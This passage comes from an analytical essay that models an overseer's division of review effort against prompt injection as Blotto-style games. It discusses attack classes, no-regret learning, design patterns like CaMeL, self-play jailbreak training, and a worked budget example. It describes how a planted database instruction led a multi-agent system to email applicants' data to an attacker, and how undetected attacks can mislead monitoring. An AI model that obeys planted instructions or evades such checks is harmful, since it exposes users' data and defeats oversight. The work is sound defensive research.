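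The weakest-link formula gives these answers because it assumes that each contest needs its own effort. But an expert who reads a document can look for all six classes at once. If effort on one class counts in full for the other five on the same channel, 60 units are equivalent to 360 spread over 24 contests, and the chance returns to 7.5%. If only 20% carries over, they are equivalent to 120, and the chance is 2.5%. The 1.25% figure is correct only if a check for one class gives no protection against the others. The number of contests should therefore depend on which defences need separate effort, not on how finely someone has divided the list.

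The stable 30% can also mislead. It assumes that an attacker who succeeds with one class gains a sixth of the channel's value, but one working technique may give him all of it. The overseer then has to hold all six classes to hold the channel. If each class still needs separate effort, the channel's 60 units are worth only 10, and its share falls from 30% to 5%.

### The case for a workable list

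An overseer can still benefit from an incomplete list, because attackers reuse a small number of ideas. According to Constantin, the four attacks on AI agents published in July 2026 exploited the same flaw in different ways. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a competition that produced 1,433 successful attacks, many of which did not depend on the agent's field of work. Essentially the same trick got a false approval past an expenses agent and made a supply agent order 50 times too much.

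PIAtlas supports this view. In the benchmarks, 77% of templates used only one or two classes, and none of the 13 public incidents needed more than three. Damianakis and Psounis also compared their classes with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classifications. About half of these categories fitted at least one class, and the others described something else, such as the attacker's goal. None needed a seventh class. The comparison covers only what people had already described, so it cannot rule out a new class.

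Training on known techniques may also give some protection against unknown ones. *ToolHazard* (2026) trained a model on three attack strategies and tested it on three others. The attack success rate was 26.9%, compared with 28.8% for a model trained without attacks and 25.5% for one trained on all six strategies. Training on three strategies gave more than half the benefit of training on all six, but even the full benefit was small, at 3.3 percentage points.

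Some evidence suggests that the list of attacks cannot be fixed in advance. Huang, Payne and colleagues had found in earlier work that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to injections that worked on smaller models. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, they generated large numbers of strategies unlike the known ones, and report that whimsical ones broke AI agents. The apparent clustering of attacks may also partly reflect how people write benchmarks. When Damianakis and Psounis grouped templates by computer, two templates from different benchmarks almost never fell into the same group, even if they used exactly the same techniques.

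A short list of broad classes is easier to maintain than a long list of specific attacks, because most new attacks can be added to an existing class as techniques or specific forms. AutoPI reads its list from a file, so its next search can include new entries without changes to the program. The 24 combinations of channel and class also make a manageable checklist for testing, though they are a poor way to count contests.

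Damianakis and Psounis add a class of attack only if it works through a part of the text that no existing class covers, cannot be expressed as a technique in an existing class, and needs a different kind of defence. It must also appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents. These rules keep the list stable enough to compare results over time, but an overseer that waited for the list to change would be unprepared for the first attacks of a new kind.

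## Ways to allocate review when the assumptions fail

When an overseer's channels are linked or its list of attacks is incomplete, the overseer can solve a game that describes its system more accurately, adjust its allocation as results come in, redesign the system so that fewer channels need review, or train the model against an attacker that keeps adapting. Each option takes effort or makes the system less useful, so the overseer still has to choose among them.

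### Games with linked channels

In the game from *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games*, the overseer wins a link between two channels only if it holds both, such as documents and tool outputs that the agent combines. If the channels fall into two groups, with links only between the groups, the overseer's share of the links is X/(4Y) when X is less than 2Y, and 1 − Y/X otherwise. In the running example this is 15%, half the usual share.

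Suppose an agent compares tool outputs with documents, saved notes and facts it learned in training. Tool outputs have three links and each of the other channels has one. The overseer does nothing on 70% of days. On the remaining days it draws a random total between 0 and 400 units, puts half on tool outputs and splits the rest evenly among the other three channels. The attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to attack tool outputs alone or the other three channels together, and draws a random total between 0 and 200 units.

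The overseer only needs to know how many links each channel has, which it could count from records of the agent's work. Its plan guarantees at least a 15% share on any network, even one that doesn't divide into two groups. Adding links to a network that does divide into two groups therefore can't lower the share the overseer can guarantee, although with four channels no pattern of links lets it guarantee more than 22.5%. But the solution values every link equally and keeps the rule that more effort always wins.

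### A game inside each channel

*Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2026) drops that rule. After dividing their budgets, the two sides play a second game on each battlefield, with payoffs that depend on how much effort each side put there. On the documents channel, for example, the attacker might choose among the six PIAtlas classes while the overseer chooses which kind of check to run. The payoffs can reflect any success rates testers have measured.

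If both sides divide whole units and the total loss is the sum of the losses on each channel, an equilibrium always exists. A computer can find one by letting two simulated players learn from repeated play, or with a linear program, a standard method for optimising a linear score under linear limits. With 35 battlefields and budgets of 125 and 70, the linear program took about 80 minutes and the learning method took two. With 50 battlefields and budgets of 200 and 100, the linear program had produced no answer after more than seven hours, while the learning method took less than three. A game with four channels would be much easier to solve.

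Afiouni and colleagues also study a defender who cares only about the battlefield with the worst average result. If both sides have budgets to divide, this version may have no equilibrium. If only the defender has a budget to divide, and the payoffs change smoothly with its effort, there is an equilibrium in which it doesn't randomise its allocation. For an overseer, this score is the lowest average result among the channels, so it differs from the weakest-link objective, which is the chance of holding them all.

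The main obstacle is getting the data. If effort is counted in whole units, the overseer in the running example has 61 possible levels of effort on each channel and the attacker has 101. If each side also chooses among six options, the four channels need about 890,000 payoffs. Counting effort in blocks of 20 units reduces this to 3,456, but testers would have to measure those payoffs again for each new model. The payoff tables would also leave out any attack that nobody had listed.

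### Learning from results

An overseer can change its allocation as results come in, rather than estimate payoffs in advance. Rangers revise their patrols against poachers in much the same way. Researchers judge such methods by regret, which is the overseer's total loss minus what it would have lost by making the best single choice every time.

In the earlier two-channel game, the overseer loses 3 from an unchecked attack through documents and 1 from an unchecked attack through memory. Suppose that over ten days the overseer checks each channel on five days, while the attacker targets documents on four days and memory on six. Two of the document attacks and three of the memory attacks come on days when the overseer is checking the other channel, so it loses 9. It would have lost 6 by checking documents every day and 12 by checking memory every day. The overseer's regret is therefore 9 − 6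 = 3, or 0.3 a day.

A no-regret method shrinks the average regret towards zero over many rounds. One such method, multiplicative weights, gives each choice a weight, raises the weights of choices that would have done well, and chooses at random in proportion to the weights. The overseer doesn't have to know the attacker's budget or habits. If the attacker targets documents on a fraction q of days, the better fixed choice loses an average of the smaller of 3q and 1 − q a day, which is never more than 0.75. An overseer with little regret therefore does almost as well as the equilibrium plan in the worst case, and better against an attacker who plays badly.

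*Sampling Equilibria* (2022) gave the first no-regret method for Colonel Blotto games in which budgets differ and the two sides value battlefields differently. No-regret learning can also be used to compute an equilibrium, because when two no-regret learners play each other, their average plans approach one. *Fast, optimal, and dynamic electoral campaign budgeting* (2024) uses the sum of the learners' regrets to bound how far their average plans are from equilibrium.

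Learning during real attacks may be slow. *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2025) considers a learner with N units and K battlefields whose opponent reacts to earlier rounds. If losses range from −1 to 1, then with high probability the learner's total regret after T rounds is at most about √(K³NT), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With four channels and 60 units, this bound falls to an average of 0.1 per round after 384,000 rounds. That would take more than 1,000 years for an overseer that changed its allocation once a day, and about nine months for a program that reassigned automated checks every minute. This is a worst-case bound, so learning could be much faster in practice, but developers may replace the model several times in nine months.

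These methods can also work when the learner has a single stock of troops for all rounds, like an overseer with a fixed number of expert hours for the year. *Online Learning in Budget-Constrained Dynamic Colonel Blotto Games* (Leon, 2021) gives a method for this case whose regret still grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

### How undetected attacks mislead a learner

*Combinatorial Bandits for Sequential Learning in Colonel Blotto Games* (2019) studies a learner that sees its total loss after each round but not which battlefields it lost. An overseer may not know the total, because successful manipulation often leaves no visible sign, as in most scenarios of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

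Suppose the attacker in the two-channel game targets each channel half of the time. The overseer then loses an average of 0.5 a day if it always checks documents and 1.5 if it always checks memory. But if it notices every successful attack through memory and only 20% of those through documents, it records an average daily loss of 0.5 when it checks documents and 0.3 when it checks memory. A learning method would therefore move the checks to memory, which would reduce the recorded loss by 40% but triple the true loss.

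Random audits can correct the records. If the overseer thoroughly investigates one past day in 20, chosen at random, and finds every attack on those days, it can multiply the losses it finds by 20 to get an unbiased estimate of total losses. The estimate will be noisy if serious losses are rare. It will be too low if the investigators can't recognise some attacks, or if some of the harm comes after the investigation, as it may with a backdoor.

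### Removing channels instead of watching them

An overseer can avoid some of these problems by changing what the agent can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that follow, to different degrees, the principle that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

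| Design | How it works | What remains possible or is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | The agent can't use what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Planted text can change the contents of an email that the plan includes |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | A document can cause a wrong answer about itself |
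| Dual model | A model without tools reads untrusted text, and the planning model handles the results without seeing them | Planted text can corrupt those results |
| Code, then execute | The agent writes a program for the task before it reads untrusted content | Planted text can change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request after turning it into a query | The request can still influence the query |

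The last design deals with malicious text that a user has pasted into a request, which the others don't cover.

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which uses the fifth design. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program. A second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted content. Other software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks security rules before each tool call. A rule might forbid sending private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while performing comparably on ordinary tasks.

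In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that this protection can fail when agents work together. In their example, someone asks a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and an attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first agent reads the database and the second summarises the result, and neither changes its plan. But the second agent puts the summary into its message to the third, which treats the whole message as a request from its user and emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

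The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In their benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL on its own, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The researchers found the gap by looking for a way across the boundary between agents, and would have had little reason to suspect it from the 0.2% rate. They ran CaMeL without security rules, so the results show how well the design protects an agent's plan and don't measure protection against corrupted data.

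These designs make agents less useful. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that they can't handle tasks whose next step must depend on untrusted data, such as following the instructions in a customer's email. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) adds that a fixed plan may fail when circumstances change during the task, and that hiding tool outputs from the model can remove information it needs. The controls that Damianakis and Psounis tested also made agents much worse at ordinary tasks. With multi-CaMeL, the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest ones. Running costs also rise, since *PlanGuard* (2026), for example, needs two extra model calls to compare an agent's actions with a plan from an isolated model.

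### When closing a channel is worth the cost

Paarporn and Marden's formulas show how much an overseer should be willing to give up to close one of the four channels in the running example. Let k be the amount given up, measured in units of review and including any usefulness the system loses. The attacker can still use all 100 units on the other three channels.

Under the weakest-link objective, the overseer's chance of success is 60/800 with four channels. If closing one channel takes k units of the budget, the chance with the remaining three is (60 − k)/600. The two are equal at k = 15, so closing the channel improves the overseer's chance if it takes less than 15 units, a quarter of the budget.

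Under the sum-of-channels objective, the overseer keeps the full value of the closed channel and holds a fraction (60 − k)/200 of the other three. Its total is therefore 1 + 3(60 − k)/200 channels, compared with 1.2 if all four stay open. Closing the channel is better if it takes less than 46.7 units.

| Cost of closing one channel | Chance of holding every channel | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|
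| Channel left open | 7.5% | 30% |
| 0 | 10% | 47.5% |
| 15 | 7.5% | 41.9% |
| 30 | 5% | 36.3% |
| 46.7 | 2.2% | 30% |

The limit is higher when losses add up because closing a channel secures its whole value. Under the weakest-link objective, the attacker can still win through any of the other three channels.

These figures assume that each side has to stay within its budget only on average. If the budgets are hard limits, the 46.7 falls to about 26.7. An overseer with slightly more than 33.3 units left can put them all on one of the three open channels, chosen at random. The attacker can't match that amount on all three, so the overseer holds at least a third of a channel on average, plus the closed one. With less than 33.3 units left, the overseer loses all three open channels.

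The calculation also assumes that the design removes all harm from the closed channel. If planted text can no longer direct the agent but can still corrupt its data, and the corrupted data does half as much harm, the 46.7 falls to 20. If corrupted data alone can defeat an overseer with a weakest-link objective, closing the channel this way gains nothing.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

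Developers can also train a model against an attacker that changes as the model improves. In Self-RedTeam, the method introduced in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one model is trained to play both sides. The attacker disguises harmful requests and makes harmless ones look suspicious, and the defender answers them. A separate model judges whether each answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal, and these judgments determine each side's reward.

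Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to every possible prompt. If some prompt produced an unsafe response, which scores −1 for the defender, the attacker could send it every time, so the defender would average −1 at equilibrium. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would have a reason to change its plan, and the game would not be at equilibrium.

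This guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't prove that it will. The judge determines what counts as safe, so the guarantee doesn't cover attacks that fool the judge. The agent must also be able to refuse, and refusing must count as safe. An agent that stops work whenever it sees something suspicious may meet that condition and still let an attacker block payments or medical messages. If such a failure counts as a loss, the proof no longer holds.

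In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier theorem guarantees safety only on average, so a defender could offset an occasional unsafe response to a prompt with good responses at other times. They use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender gives the best available response to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. Since refusing scores at least 0, none of these responses can score below 0. But this definition assumes most of what training has to achieve, and they acknowledge that computing such an equilibrium exactly is generally infeasible for language models.

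MAGIC alternates between training an attacker model and training a separate defender model. The table shows its results for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, measured as the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack produced a harmful answer.

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests, WildGuardTest | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Disguised requests, WildJailbreak | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
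| An automated attack, AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |
| Conversations of several turns, X-Teaming | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |

MAGIC did very well against fixed sets of disguised requests and much worse against attackers that could search or hold a conversation. The last row counts a request as broken if any of ten strategies worked. Wen and colleagues used the same judge model for training and for many of their tests, which could have inflated some of the results. Liu and colleagues also tested Self-RedTeam with other judges, and the method still improved safety.

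It is less clear how much the changing attacker contributes. For a 14-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues found that disguised requests from WildJailbreak succeeded 37.2% of the time after they trained both the attacker and the defender, compared with 50.5% after they trained the defender on a fixed set of attacks. When Wen and colleagues stopped their attacker from learning, WildJailbreak requests succeeded 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the full version, but the defender answered only 81% of harmless requests on another test instead of 95%. The changing attacker may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the defender from refusing too much.

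Self-play also produced more varied attacks, which could help an overseer cover more techniques. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's attacks.

The method takes little compute for small models. Self-play took 44–48% longer than training the defender alone, and most of Liu and colleagues' experiments finished in two to four hours on four processors. MAGIC's attacker depends heavily on its initial training examples, which a stronger model helped write. Both studies tested jailbreaks, not prompt injections, so neither shows whether the training would protect an agent that reads planted text in documents or memory.

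### A worked division of the 60 units

The following division uses guessed inputs to show which quantities matter, so an overseer should not treat it as an optimal plan. It assumes that the total loss is the sum of the losses across channels, that budgets hold on average, and that the overseer has already closed any channel it could close with little effort. The overseer has listed four channels and missed a fifth, and each is worth 1.

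| Use | Units | Assumed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shared defences, such as training against injections | 20 | Each unit protects as much as 1.75 units of channel review |
| Channel-by-channel review, divided at random | 24 | Each unit counts once |
| Random audits | 10 | Each unit protects half as much as a unit of channel review |
| Search for unlisted attacks | 6 | 50% chance of finding the fifth channel |

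The figure of 1.75 comes from the earlier calculation of reusable effort, assuming a quarter of the effort on one channel carries over to each of the other three. The first three uses together protect as much as 64 units of channel review (35 + 24 + 5). Against an attacker with 100 units, this holds 32% of the channels the overseer knows about. If the search finds the fifth channel, the overseer holds 32% of the total value. If not, it holds 25.6%. The average is 28.8%, compared with 24% if all 60 units went to reviewing the four listed channels.

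| Change to the assumptions | Overseer's share |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| The attacker can get past the shared defences | 13.1% |
| Audits give no direct protection | 26.6% |
| The search never finds the fifth channel | 25.6% |
| The search always finds it | 32.0% |

The value of shared defences matters most. If a unit of shared defences is worth 1.75 units of channel review, moving all 24 review units to shared defences would raise the share to 36.9%. But if the attacker found a way past those defences, the share would fall to about 2%. In this model, the highest average share always comes from putting all 44 units into whichever use is worth more per unit. Splitting them lowers that average but limits the loss if the estimate is wrong.

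Audits can reveal that the shared defences have stopped working. The overseer could then move 20 units from shared defences to channel review and hold a 22.1% share, while an overseer without audits would keep relying on the failed defences and hold 15.3%. If the shared defences still work, moving the audits' 10 units to channel review would raise the share to 31.1%. If audits detect a failure at once, they are worth their 10 units when the chance of failure is above 25%.

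The search is worth its six units if it has more than a 37.5% chance of finding the fifth channel. The case for it is much stronger if a single breach defeats the overseer, because reviewing only the listed channels would then give no chance of success, while this division gives a 3.2% chance.

An overseer could estimate the first of these quantities by measuring how well each channel resists attacks before and after adding a shared defence. Audits would show how often attacks get past that defence. To estimate the search's chance of success, the overseer could hide a known weakness in a test copy of the system and record how often the searchers find it. However, a weakness that someone has thought of in advance may be easier to find than a real one.
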